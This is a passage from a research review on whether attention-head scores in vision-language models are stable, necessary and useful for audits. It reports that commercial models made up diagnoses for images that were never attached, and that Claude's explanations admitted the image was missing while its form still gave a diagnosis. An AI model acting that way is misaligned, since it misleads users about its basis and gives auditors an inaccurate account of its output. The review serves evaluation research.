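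The lists share many heads but have very different effects, and the most influential heads may not be among those they share. In Qwen-VL 3B, removing a single head from the original list flipped 41.1% of the "usually" answers, yet removing the whole new promoting group flipped only 1.4%. Alternatively, the new group may contain both that head and heads that read the blue, so that removing both sides of the conflict leaves "red" as the highest-scoring answer. The 61% overlap also doesn't distinguish promoting heads from suppressing ones, so some shared heads may have opposite roles in the two lists. A head-by-head comparison would narrow down these explanations.

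### Settings and noise levels in text-only models

Researchers have known about this sensitivity since at least 2024, when Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example showed that ablation and patching can pick out different components. In the same year, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned that the metrics for evaluating circuits are not robust. Méloux and colleagues cite that work as early evidence that results depend on how researchers disturb the model, and their own experiments confirm that this choice also affects which connections a circuit includes.

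They searched for circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with seven combinations of settings and compared each result with the most central of the seven, the reference circuit. Three of the combinations differ only in the replacement value. Their Jaccard indices with the reference were:

| Replacement value | Later year | Recipient | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
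| Separate average for each position | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Value from the comparison input | 0.57 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The results are fairly stable for verb agreement but not for the other two tasks. The later-year task is the most informative of the three, because on verb agreement and the remaining task the circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

The lowest index on that task with the same estimation method was 0.086, which came from changing both the replacement value and the way of combining scores across prompts (the median instead of the sum). Méloux and colleagues describe the result as an almost disjoint circuit. Size explains part of the gap, since circuits with 10 and 28 connections can't have an index above 0.36, but these two share only three connections. Size fully explains the 0.57 in the table, because all 16 connections in the smaller circuit also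 belong to the reference circuit. In that case, changing the replacement value removed connections but added none.

A small set of connections can persist under even larger changes. In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the data, the intervention, the estimation method and other settings together, producing 330 circuits for the later-year task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and the published ranking lists four that appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. One of these four connections runs directly from an attention head to the output.

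The strength of the intervention matters too. Méloux and colleagues added noise to GPT-2 small's word vectors at nine levels between 0.01 and 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at about 0.2. Noise at that level may disturb some prompts slightly and others severely. They recommend repeating the search for circuits at several noise levels, because a result at one level may not hold at another.

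### Instability or a different question?

A new comparison input may give a different list of heads. This could be instability or a correct result for a different question, depending on the claim. If the claim is that certain heads read color, a green strawberry and a purple one should work equally well as comparison pictures, and a different list for each would count against the claim. A picture of a banana changes the object as well as the color, so a different list would be less of a problem.

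We should expect head rankings to differ if the model uses different heads to follow different sources. Zhang and colleagues ranked heads by their direct contribution to following the text and to following the picture, and the two top-40 lists had five heads in common, compared with about two expected by chance.

The test suggested earlier for prompt templates can also separate these two cases. If head lists from different comparisons overlap less than lists resampled from the same comparison, the next step is to ablate each list in both tasks. If ablating each list harms its own task more than ablating the other list does, the lists contain heads with different functions. If the two ablations do equal damage in each task, the lists are probably alternative selections from one mechanism. A list is unreliable if ablating it does no more damage than ablating matched random heads.

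The ablations by Lietzow and colleagues come close to this test. In four of the five models, each selection flips more answers of its own kind than the other selection does, which favors the "different question" reading. In the fifth, PaliGemma 10B, the two selections flip almost the same share of answers about the picture (1.7% and 1.8%). The evidence would be stronger with new pictures and matched random heads.

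The test also applies to replacement values, but there a different result usually weakens the evaluator's claim. Evaluators use both zero and the average to support the same claim, that a head carries information about the picture. If a head matters only when zero replaces its output, the effect is real but probably comes from the constant part of that output, so it no longer supports the claim about the picture.

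A remaining problem is that a head selected by changing the question may respond to the word "usually" rather than to the conflict between memory and picture. Lietzow and colleagues propose crossing both questions with both pictures. If E is the effect of removing a head on the lead of "red", the quantity of interest is

interaction = [E(usually, blue) − E(usually, red)] − [E(here, blue) − E(here, red)]

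where "blue" and "red" are the colors of the pictured strawberry. Suppose removing a head lowers the lead by 2 whenever the question contains "usually". The interaction is then (−2 + 2) − (0 − 0) = 0, so the head responds to the wording. If removing it lowers the lead by 2 only when the question is "usually" and the strawberry is blue, the interaction is −2, and the head is involved in resolving the conflict.

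## Does a stable set of heads show that the model needs those heads?

No, a method can return the same heads every time and still miss the ones the model relies on. Kadir and Sonntag used the method from *Gaze Heads* to rank the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to the comic panel in question. As with their other rankings, they got almost the same top 100 from two random halves of the data. When they stopped those 100 heads from attending to the image and asked the model what a photograph showed, its average probability of the right answer went from 99.5% to 99.6%.

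The list is stable because these heads attend to much the same places whichever images the researcher uses, and they would do so whether or not the model's answer depended on them.

### Blocking twelve sets of heads

Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 lists of 100 heads, one for each combination of two prompts, three token positions and two picture collections. For the necessity test, they showed the model 400 photographs, each with four lettered options, and blocked the selected heads' attention to all image tokens. They then repeated this with an unrelated photograph that matched none of the options:

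necessity = (drop in P(correct), matching photo) − (drop in P(correct), unrelated photo)

In one run with heads found from "Find" prompts and photographs, the probability fell from 0.995 to 0.883 with the matching photo and rose from 0.217 to 0.230 with the unrelated one. The necessity score is the sum of the fall and the rise, 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

| Prompt used to find the heads | Attention measured at | Necessity, comics list | Necessity, photograph list |
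|---|---|---|---|
| "N-th panel" question | Last token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| "N-th panel" question | Words of the question | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| "N-th panel" question | Words of the answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| "Find" prompt | Last token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| "Find" prompt | Words of the prompt | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| "Find" prompt | Words of the answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |

Each list was compared with random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer. The random sets' scores averaged within 0.004 of zero. All four lists from the words of the question or prompt scored higher than every random set, as did three of the four lists from the words of the answer, but none of the last-token lists did.

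### How many random sets are enough?

The rank p-value measures how unusual a selected set is among random ones. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the selected set, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the selected set were no different from a random one, each of the 21 sets would be equally likely to rank first.

That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Kadir and Sonntag ran 12 such tests, which makes it more likely that at least one would pass by chance. They used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. The smallest p-value must therefore be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random sets. They drew 250 for each of the two strongest lists. Both lists beat all 250, giving p = 1/251 and a corrected value of 0.048. Their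 scores were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random average.

The other ten lists were each compared with only 20 random sets, too few for any score to survive the correction, so failing it is not evidence against them.

A low p-value also doesn't mean an effect is large. In another test, described below, a last-token list scored only 0.001 but still beat all 100 of its random sets, because those sets had almost identical scores. An evaluator needs to report the effect's size along with its rank.

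### Ruling out generic damage

Blocking many heads can make answers worse simply by disrupting the model, which researchers call generic damage. The unrelated photograph is a poor control for this because the model is already close to guessing on those questions, so disruption can't lower its accuracy much. Subtracting the result for that photograph mostly adds noise, making the confidence intervals 1.5 to 7 times as wide. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge this and add several other controls.

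One control applied the necessity test, which blocks heads from attending to the image, to sets of heads chosen to cause harm. These included the 100 heads that attend most to text, all 96 heads in three adjacent layers, and 400 random heads. None scored above 0.025, but these low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a head that mostly reads text loses little when it can't attend to the image. When the researchers blocked attention to text instead, on a question the model could answer from text alone, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.23 to 0.78 for most of these sets.

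Two other comparisons are more convincing. The 100 heads that attend most to images scored −0.002, so heavy image attention is not enough to make a set of heads necessary. Blocking the heads on the strongest photograph list from the image had almost no effect on the question that the model could answer from text, so its general ability to answer lettered questions was intact.

The best control hides regions of equal size. Kadir and Sonntag put four photographs in a two-by-two grid and hid one cell from the selected heads, either the cell with the answer or another one:

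score = P(correct, other cell hidden) − P(correct, answer's cell hidden)

Both terms involve the same heads and the same number of hidden tokens, so generic damage should cancel out. The eight lists from the question's or answer's words scored between 0.18 and 0.38, while the four last-token lists scored at most 0.007. Graying out the cell itself, which removes the information from every head, scored 0.716. These results are strong evidence that the heads in the eight lists carry information from the relevant part of the picture.

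### What the lettered options leave open

The evidence that last-token heads are unnecessary applies to a narrower range of questions. For the strongest photograph list, blocking the image only at the question and option tokens gave a necessity score of 0.140, slightly higher than blocking it everywhere. Blocking it only at the last token gave 0.000. The model probably compares the photograph with each option as it processes that option, and the last token then gets the chosen letter from the text.

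If so, heads that read the image at the last token play no role in this test, but they might matter for a one-word answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found that nearly all the image information for such an answer went directly to the tokens at the end of the prompt. Kadir and Sonntag's necessity questions also never ask about a particular panel, which is how the *Gaze Heads* recipe finds its heads.

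In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to write the coordinates of a box around an object and zeroed the outputs of selected heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing 20 heads found from attention at the answer's tokens lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 20.4%, while removing 20 found at the prompt's tokens lowered it to 51.1%. Kadir and Sonntag found the opposite order in the same model, where "Find" lists from the prompt's words mattered more than those from the answer's words. The two tests used different answer formats, but that may not be the only cause, because the interventions also differed. Zeroing a head also removes the information it takes from text.

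### Steering toward part of a picture

Steering tests whether forcing heads to look somewhere changes the answer. Kadir and Sonntag used another grid of four photographs and calculated

steering = P(correct, heads pointed at its cell) − P(correct, heads pointed at another cell)

They directed a head's attention to a cell by adding 10,000 to the head's raw attention scores for the tokens in that cell and subtracting 10,000 from its scores for the rest of the image. The table compares each selected list with the average of its 20 random sets.

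| Prompt and tokens used to find the heads | Comics list | Random average | Photograph list | Random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "N-th panel", last token | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| "N-th panel", question | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| "N-th panel", answer | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| "Find", last token | −0.303 | 0.303 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| "Find", prompt | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
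| "Find", answer | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

No list did significantly better than its random sets, with p-values from 0.14 to 1. Two lists pushed the model away from the target cell, while random heads from the same layers pushed it toward that cell on average.

Individual random sets varied widely around their averages, scoring anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84. The best selected list scored 0.173, so comparing it with a single random set could make it look like a great success or a failure, depending on which set was drawn. Necessity scores vary much less between random sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 for the two strongest lists, so a single random set is less misleading there.

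The result also depends on how the random heads are chosen. When Kadir and Sonntag matched them by image attention as well as by layer, four of the "N-th panel" lists beat all 20 of their random sets.

### Steering too hard

Random heads may do so well because the steering is so strong. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the raw scores, so a bias of 10,000 moves all of a head's attention to the target cell and leaves none for the text. This happens whether or not the head normally reads images, which removes the difference between selected and random heads.

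A bias of 3 preserves that difference. It multiplies the target cell's weights by about 20 (e³) and divides the other cells' weights by the same factor, before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a typical selected head gives 17% of its attention to the image, a typical random head gives 5%, and both spread that attention evenly over the four cells. After steering, the selected head would give the target cell about 51% of its attention, and the random head would give it about 21%. With a bias of 10, both heads would give the target cell more than 99%.

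Kadir and Sonntag's small pilot of weaker steering fits this explanation. With a bias of 3, the two "Find" lists from the prompt's words scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The comics list from the *Gaze Heads* recipe scored 0.308, while its random sets averaged −0.134. Each list beat all five of its random sets, but with only five sets, no p-value could be lower than 1/6. The gaps are large enough that the conclusion "steering does not identify special heads" probably applies only to very strong steering.

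### Two published claims

*Gaze Heads* reports that steering its top 100 heads made a vision-language model describe a chosen comic panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% for random heads. The random heads came from layers 20 to 35, but the selected heads cluster in layers 20 to 28, so about half of the random heads probably came from layers after 28. The scoring rule also counts an answer as a miss if it is nearly identical to the unsteered answer, which lowers the score of heads that have no effect.

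The choice of control matters here too. Steering succeeded 38.6% of the time with random heads drawn from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, still far below 83.1%. Heads chosen by two other published methods for finding image-attending heads reached 69.0% and 60.2%, so the steering effect is not unique to gaze heads. On ordinary photographs, steering gaze heads led the model to name the object in the target region in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random heads.

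Kadir and Sonntag's results weaken the claim that these heads control where a model looks in general, since the same recipe, using the comics list, scored about zero on their photo grids. The results do not show how many matched random sets would perform in the original comics experiment, so the narrower claim about comics remains open. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) separately identified 32 heads that read the next item from an image, and 23 of them are in the published top 100, compared with about three expected by chance. None of its 16 language heads is on that list. This gives some support to the description of what gaze heads do, but it does not show that a model needs them.

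Park, Choi and colleagues make the second claim, that a few "visual retrieval heads" are necessary for locating objects, and their evidence is stronger. Removing 20 of these heads caused large drops in performance in all eleven VLMs tested, while removing 20 random heads had little effect. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5 to 10 examples identified nearly the same top 20 heads as 200 examples did, so here the list is both stable and important to the task.

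The role of these heads is less certain because the random heads in their controls did not come from the same layers as the selected ones. Park, Choi and colleagues point out that the damaged models still wrote properly formatted boxes, though in the wrong places. That rules out a general collapse, but the heads could still carry many kinds of image information besides the location of the requested object.

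### Results on other models

Only Qwen3-VL-8B has results for all 12 lists. In Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the "Find" photograph list from the prompt's words again beat all 20 random sets, but with lower scores of 0.054 and 0.029. The equivalent "N-th panel" list did not beat its random sets in either model. A last-token list beat its random sets in Qwen2-VL-7B, with a score of 0.024.

Kadir and Sonntag then tested five more models on eight benchmarks, using one random set for each selected list. All 25 lists from the question's or answer's words had higher necessity scores than their random sets. With a single random set, p cannot be lower than 0.5 for any one list. The 25 lists are also not independent, because lists from the same model share many heads. If we count each model once, the probability that all five would score higher than their random sets by chance is 1/32, or about 3%.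 This is reasonable evidence that the effect extends beyond one model.

The contrast with last-token lists is less general, because in Qwen3.5-9B the last-token list scored 0.223, about the same as the other lists. Some of the benchmarks also have flaws. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right option 73% of the time when given an unrelated image, so many of those questions do not test whether a model uses the image.

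A very small p-value can make it easy to overlook that only one random set was tested. On 11 tasks, 20 heads from the *Gaze Heads* recipe had an average steering score of 0.139, compared with 0.102 for one random set. The p-value for this difference is about 3 in 10 billion, but it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. It shows that this list steers better than this random set, but another random set might have beaten both.

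### Heads that point and heads that write

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, selected heads by their attention and their output. "Pointer" heads give most of their attention to the relevant image when the input contains several. To find "writer" heads, the researchers trained a small network on each head's output and tested whether it could pick out the relevant image from 1,200 candidates.

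In each of four VLMs, the top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers shared 35 to 47 heads. The researchers divided the heads into three groups: those on both lists, only the pointer list, or only the writer list. They then zeroed heads from each group while the model read questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?"

Heads on both lists had the most consistent effect. The published figures are most detailed for a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy it lost than with random heads when choosing between two images.

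| Heads removed | On both lists | Pointer only | Writer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 21.3 | 13.2 | 1.7 |

The writer-only heads are another example of heads that are stable but have not been shown to be necessary. In the four main models, 84 to 87 of the top 100 writers were the same in both halves of the test data, and the relevant image can be clearly identified from these heads' outputs. Yet removing the writer-only heads, those that are not also pointers, hardly affected the answer. The model may not use their information, or other heads may supply it too.

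It is less certain that a head needs both properties to matter. The heads on both lists also tend to be better pointers, so stronger pointing alone could explain part of the difference. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five of these heads that the researchers removed rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 as pointers, while the first five pointer-only heads rank 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. In the same model, when there were five or more images, removing at least 25 pointer-only heads did at least as much damage as removing heads on both lists. The random controls were three draws from the whole model, so they do not account for which layers the heads are in. A fairer test would compare heads that point equally well but differ in how much they write.

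### Matching the size of the disturbance

Random heads from the same layers control for where an intervention happens, but not for how large it is. Kadir and Sonntag's selected heads give the image three to six times as much attention as their layer-matched random heads, so blocking the selected heads removes more attention to the image. Matching the random heads by image attention helps, but the random sets still cover a narrower range than the selected ones.

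Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, match the size exactly. They studied image classifiers and removed whole blocks, not single attention heads. Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ adds a change of Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. Their control adds the same numbers in shuffled order, so the change has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The quantity of interest is

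content effect = damage from the real ablation − damage from the shuffled one

In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount. The average content effect was −0.016 points. Most of the loss would follow from any change of that size, so the ablation alone does not show that each block contributes something specific to accuracy.

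The test can detect specific effects. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones. But shuffling can be too harsh, because it may put large values where the model normally has small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled ablation did 10.1 points of damage and the real one only 1.4. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that flips the signs of randomly chosen values without moving them, and the average result was similar.

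A result from one shuffle is no more reliable than a result from one random set of heads. In the first block of Swin-T, another classifier, a single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32 points.

The same control would work for a head in a VLM if the researcher shuffled the change after W_O, the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. It would have to cover groups of heads as well as single ones. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision model together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points. Shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points, even when the blocks within each stage shared a shuffle, which kept their changes aligned with one another. Removing one block at a time barely revealed the blocks' specific contribution, which became clear only when all six were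 removed.

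## What can head scores support in an audit of a multimodal model?

Head scores can support a claim about how image information reaches an answer, once another test has shown that the answer depends on the image. Changing the image is a better test of that dependence than head scores are, because it is more direct, takes only a few runs per question, and works on models whose weights the auditor can't see. Head scores may also help explain why a model failed, but they can't show that it lacks a capability, and there is little evidence that they predict its performance on new inputs.

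### Does the model use the image?

The simplest test is to withhold the image. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt said that one image was attached when none was, and asked the model to fill in a form that included a diagnosis field. Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. Without the patient description, it refused every time. GPT-5.4 made up diagnoses for every type of patient, while Gemini rarely did.

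In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered a diagnosis in the form. An auditor who read only the explanations would have counted these responses as refusals. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 times, while GPT-5.4, tested with a different patient, kept giving the same main diagnosis. An audit that uses only one wording can therefore miss the problem. Head scores have the same weakness, since heads scored on "skin mole" prompts might explain a behavior that disappears with a synonym.

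An audit can replace the image as well as withhold it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) calls a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is missing or uninformative. It compares the real image with a blank one, a pixel-shuffled one, a similar but wrong one, and no image.

The choice among these conditions can change the result, just as the choice of replacement value can change a head's score. Lotfinia and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers without a radiograph. When they replaced every radiograph with the same cat photo, it answered "No" to every question about whether a finding was present, so it kept only the answers for which "No" was right.

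Swapping in another patient's radiograph keeps the input realistic. Besides the opposite-answer swap described earlier, Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in a radiograph for which the same answer was correct, and compared how often the model's correct answers changed:

premium = share changed (opposite-answer swap) − share changed (same-answer swap)

The premium is the share of correct answers that change after the opposite-answer swap minus the share that change after the same-answer swap, so it is about zero for a model that reacts to any new picture, whatever it shows. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers after the opposite-answer swap and 25.7% after the same-answer swap, a premium of 22.7 points. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6%, a premium of 1.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judged by the opposite-answer swap alone, Mistral would have seemed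 to make some use of the finding in the radiograph.

Challenging the model's answers is not a good alternative. When Felizzi and colleagues expressed vague doubt about a medical model's answers, it changed 62.5% of those it had given with the real image and 51.8% of those it had given with a blank one. When they falsely claimed that others agreed on a different answer, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively. The model kept its answers about a blank image roughly as often as its answers about a real one, so keeping an answer is not a sign that it used the image.

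Head scores add little to any of this. Image information can reach the answer only through attention heads, so stopping every head from reading the image amounts to withholding the image. An auditor learns something new only from an intervention that treats some heads differently from others, and the result then concerns the route image information takes to the answer.

### Will it hold up on new inputs?

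Auditors can test a multimodal model directly by trying new inputs. Head scores would be worth the extra work if they predicted performance on inputs that nobody had tried, but that requires a head to have the same function in general use as in the test that produced its score.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text and concluded that their behavior rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For example, one head that earlier research had identified as measuring the width of a line of text also links the two halves of years split into separate tokens, and the parts of long words.

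To test another head, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. Yet in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest responses did not fit this pattern. Researchers had singled out a third head because it picks the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant.

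These examples come from text, but the third one suggests a problem for VLM audits. A similar head in a VLM would score high on any test with lettered options, including one about charts, without doing anything specific to charts. An auditor can look for this by checking what the selected heads do on unrelated inputs. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

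A more limited goal is to predict whether a particular answer is correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found that the focus of a model's attention was almost uncorrelated with correctness, despite the common belief that sharply focused attention is a sign of a reliable answer. The study measured how spread out the attention to the picture was and how many separate areas it covered in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Across 3,090 answers, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001.

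The table compares several predictors on yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of attention | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
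| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on the residual stream | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

This is strong evidence against using attention maps as a sign of reliability, but it is weaker evidence about heads. Mann and colleagues averaged the attention of all the heads in a layer, which could have hidden a few informative heads. In a second test, they used only the heads that contribute most directly to the answer, and attention still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. Neither test used causal head scores.

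The trained classifier is the most promising option for flagging doubtful answers, but it needs access to the model's internals and labeled examples from the same benchmark. Across four benchmarks, it beat the model's own confidence in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

The timing of attention may be more informative than its focus. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied three VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they wrote long chains of reasoning. They found that peaks in attention to the image, when it rose above its recent average, predict a correct answer. Blocking attention to the image at these peaks lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 points at random other moments.

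Ten heads accounted for more than 40% of these peaks, and zeroing them reproduced most of the drop in accuracy. This suggests that a short list of heads can matter even in long reasoning. But the main results include no comparison with ten random heads from the same layers.

### Do heads belong to capabilities?

An auditor could infer a great deal from a list of attention heads if certain heads reliably served certain capabilities. Jiang, Ma and colleagues made such lists for eight functions, including recognizing objects, mathematical reasoning and inference, in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025). They divided 1,409 questions into 5,744 steps and labeled each step with the function it requires. For every head, they trained a classifier to tell from the head's output whether the model was performing a given function, and they selected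 the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers.

This procedure finds heads whose output predicts which kind of step the model is on, but those heads do not necessarily help perform that step. The classifiers used each head's output at the most important words of the answer, so a head might seem mathematical because answers to mathematical steps tend to be numbers. Each classifier also received the average output of the head's layer, so a head could score well because of other heads in that layer.

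Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the lists by intervention. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the inference heads reduced accuracy on inference steps to 1.3%, compared with 85.3% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. However, they don't describe matching the random heads to the inference heads by layer, and accuracy that close to zero could mean that the model had stopped giving usable answers. But suppressing the heads for one function hurt that function more than suppressing the heads for another did, which suggests more specific damage.

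The evidence is much weaker on outside benchmarks, where an auditor would need the lists to work. Jiang and colleagues tested 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. They suppressed the object-recognition heads on OK-VQA, a set of picture questions that require general knowledge, and the mathematics heads on Clevr-Math, a set of arithmetic questions about simple scenes.

| Model | OK-VQA before | OK-VQA after | Clevr-Math before | Clevr-Math after |
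|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% | 7% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% | 55% | 70% | 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% | 44% | 20% | 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% | 53% | 93% | 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20% | 21% | 14% | 13% |

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a significant drop across all models. But on OK-VQA, accuracy did not fall in three of the six models, and it fell by 2 or 3 points in two others, which could easily be chance with 200 questions. On Clevr-Math, it fell sharply in two models and moderately in a third. This test also had no random heads for comparison. An auditor who relied on the object-recognition list for Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have wrongly predicted a loss.

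### Did the model fail to see, or fail to use what it saw?

Suppose a model is shown a bar chart of a company's sales and gives the wrong year for the highest sales. It may have misread the bars, or it may have read them correctly and compared them wrongly. An auditor can often find out which, without intervening on any attention heads, by giving the model the same numbers as text. If it answers correctly, the problem was probably in reading the chart. If it is still wrong, it has trouble with the comparison.

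An audit can also ask the model about each step separately, using the steps that Jiang and colleagues wrote, without any intervention. An AI judge rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B as correct on 82% of the steps for recognizing objects and scenes, but on only 52% of the mathematical ones. The comparison is rough because the steps may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the model makes errors more often when using visual information than when recognizing it.

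Internal evidence can go further by showing when and where the model loses the information. Kang and colleagues took reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer and increased the model's attention to the image at moments when it would have been expected to peak. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points, while the same increase at random moments lowered it by 0.6. Some failures therefore seem to happen because the model does not attend to the image again when the reasoning requires it, which a test that only swaps pictures could not have shown.

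Mann and colleagues describe a different kind of failure. When they asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar, it wrongly answered "No", although its attention was sharply focused. They converted the residual stream into a provisional answer after each layer and found that the correct answer gained support over the first ten layers but fell behind at layer 14. The model seems to have detected the collar without using that information in its final answer, but this is a single example and they did not intervene on the model. To show that layer 14 caused the error, someone would have to patch its components and recover the correct answer.

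Causal head scores can help an auditor more with this question than with any other. The auditor could edit a chart that the model misreads until the model reads it correctly, then patch heads from the successful run into the failed one. Both versions of the chart should have the same correct answer, because otherwise a patch could change the output just by carrying over a different answer.

### Does the model lack a capability?

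Ablation suppresses heads and measures the loss in performance, so it is uninformative when the model lacks the capability being tested. The two Gemma models scored 14% on Clevr-Math before the intervention and 13 to 14% after it, so these scores can't show whether the suppressed heads contribute to mathematics. The strawberry study by Lietzow and colleagues likewise had to exclude every picture the model got wrong.

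A head's high rank for a function also doesn't show that the model performs that function well. Jiang and colleagues selected the top 10% of heads for every function, so every model has "mathematics heads" by definition, even if it is bad at mathematics. Low scores don't show that a capability is absent either, because a capability spread over many heads can leave every individual score near zero.

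Strengthening heads could refute a claim that a model lacks a capability, if it made a failing model succeed. Jiang and colleagues strengthened heads by pushing their outputs in the direction associated with correct answers. One improvement they highlight is in InternVL3-8B, where accuracy on steps that require visual knowledge rose from 88.5% to 91.7%. That is three more correct answers out of 96, in a model that could already do the task.

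To support a claim that a model can't do something, an auditor has to rely on behavior, testing the model with different wordings, worked examples in the prompt, more time to reason, and perhaps some additional training. If the model still fails, that shows only that these attempts did not work.

### Who can run these tests?

Altering a head requires the model's weights or a service that makes the change on request, so most causal tests on VLM heads have used open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Behavioral tests don't require this access. Lotfinia and colleagues included a model with 119 billion parameters in theirs, and Vohra tested three commercial models.

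Outside evaluators of commercial models have received broad access, but the access they describe doesn't include the means to alter a model's internals, which causal head scores require. METR (2026) reports that, for its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided API access to the final model and a version called "railfree", along with the model's raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR doesn't list weights or any means of altering the model's internals. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the published text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, again with raw chains of thought.

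Access of this kind is enough to withhold and swap images, if the API accepts images. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), third-party assessments are meant to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, or to add evidence for them. Head scores could be such evidence, but only if the developer cooperates.

Developers can already do this work themselves, as Anthropic's study of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows. They could also let an auditor submit inputs, a list of heads and a replacement rule, then return the logits without sharing the weights. The auditor would need to check that the developer had carried out the request. One check is to include an empty list, which should reproduce the ordinary output, and a list of every head, which should destroy the answer. The auditor should also draw the random control sets,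 so that the developer can't tell which list is of interest.

Méloux and colleagues note that people increasingly propose methods of this type for safety audits and regulatory compliance, and warn that unstable results could create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. An auditor can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what would count as a convincing result.

### A test plan for "this model reads the chart"

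Suppose the model is an open one like Qwen-VL 7B, with 784 heads. "Reads the chart" is too vague to test, so the auditor replaces it with two claims:

1. When an edit to the bars makes a different answer correct, the model switches to that answer.
2. A named set of heads carries the heights of the bars toward the answer, including on charts and with wordings that the auditor did not use to find the set.

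Charts suit this test better than photographs, because a plotting program can change two bars and leave everything else identical. The auditor generates 400 bar charts with no numbers printed on the bars, using invented sales figures so the model can't know the answers from training. The auditor uses half of the charts to find the heads and the other half to test them. For each chart, the auditor asks the model which product sold the most, and each product's name is a single token.

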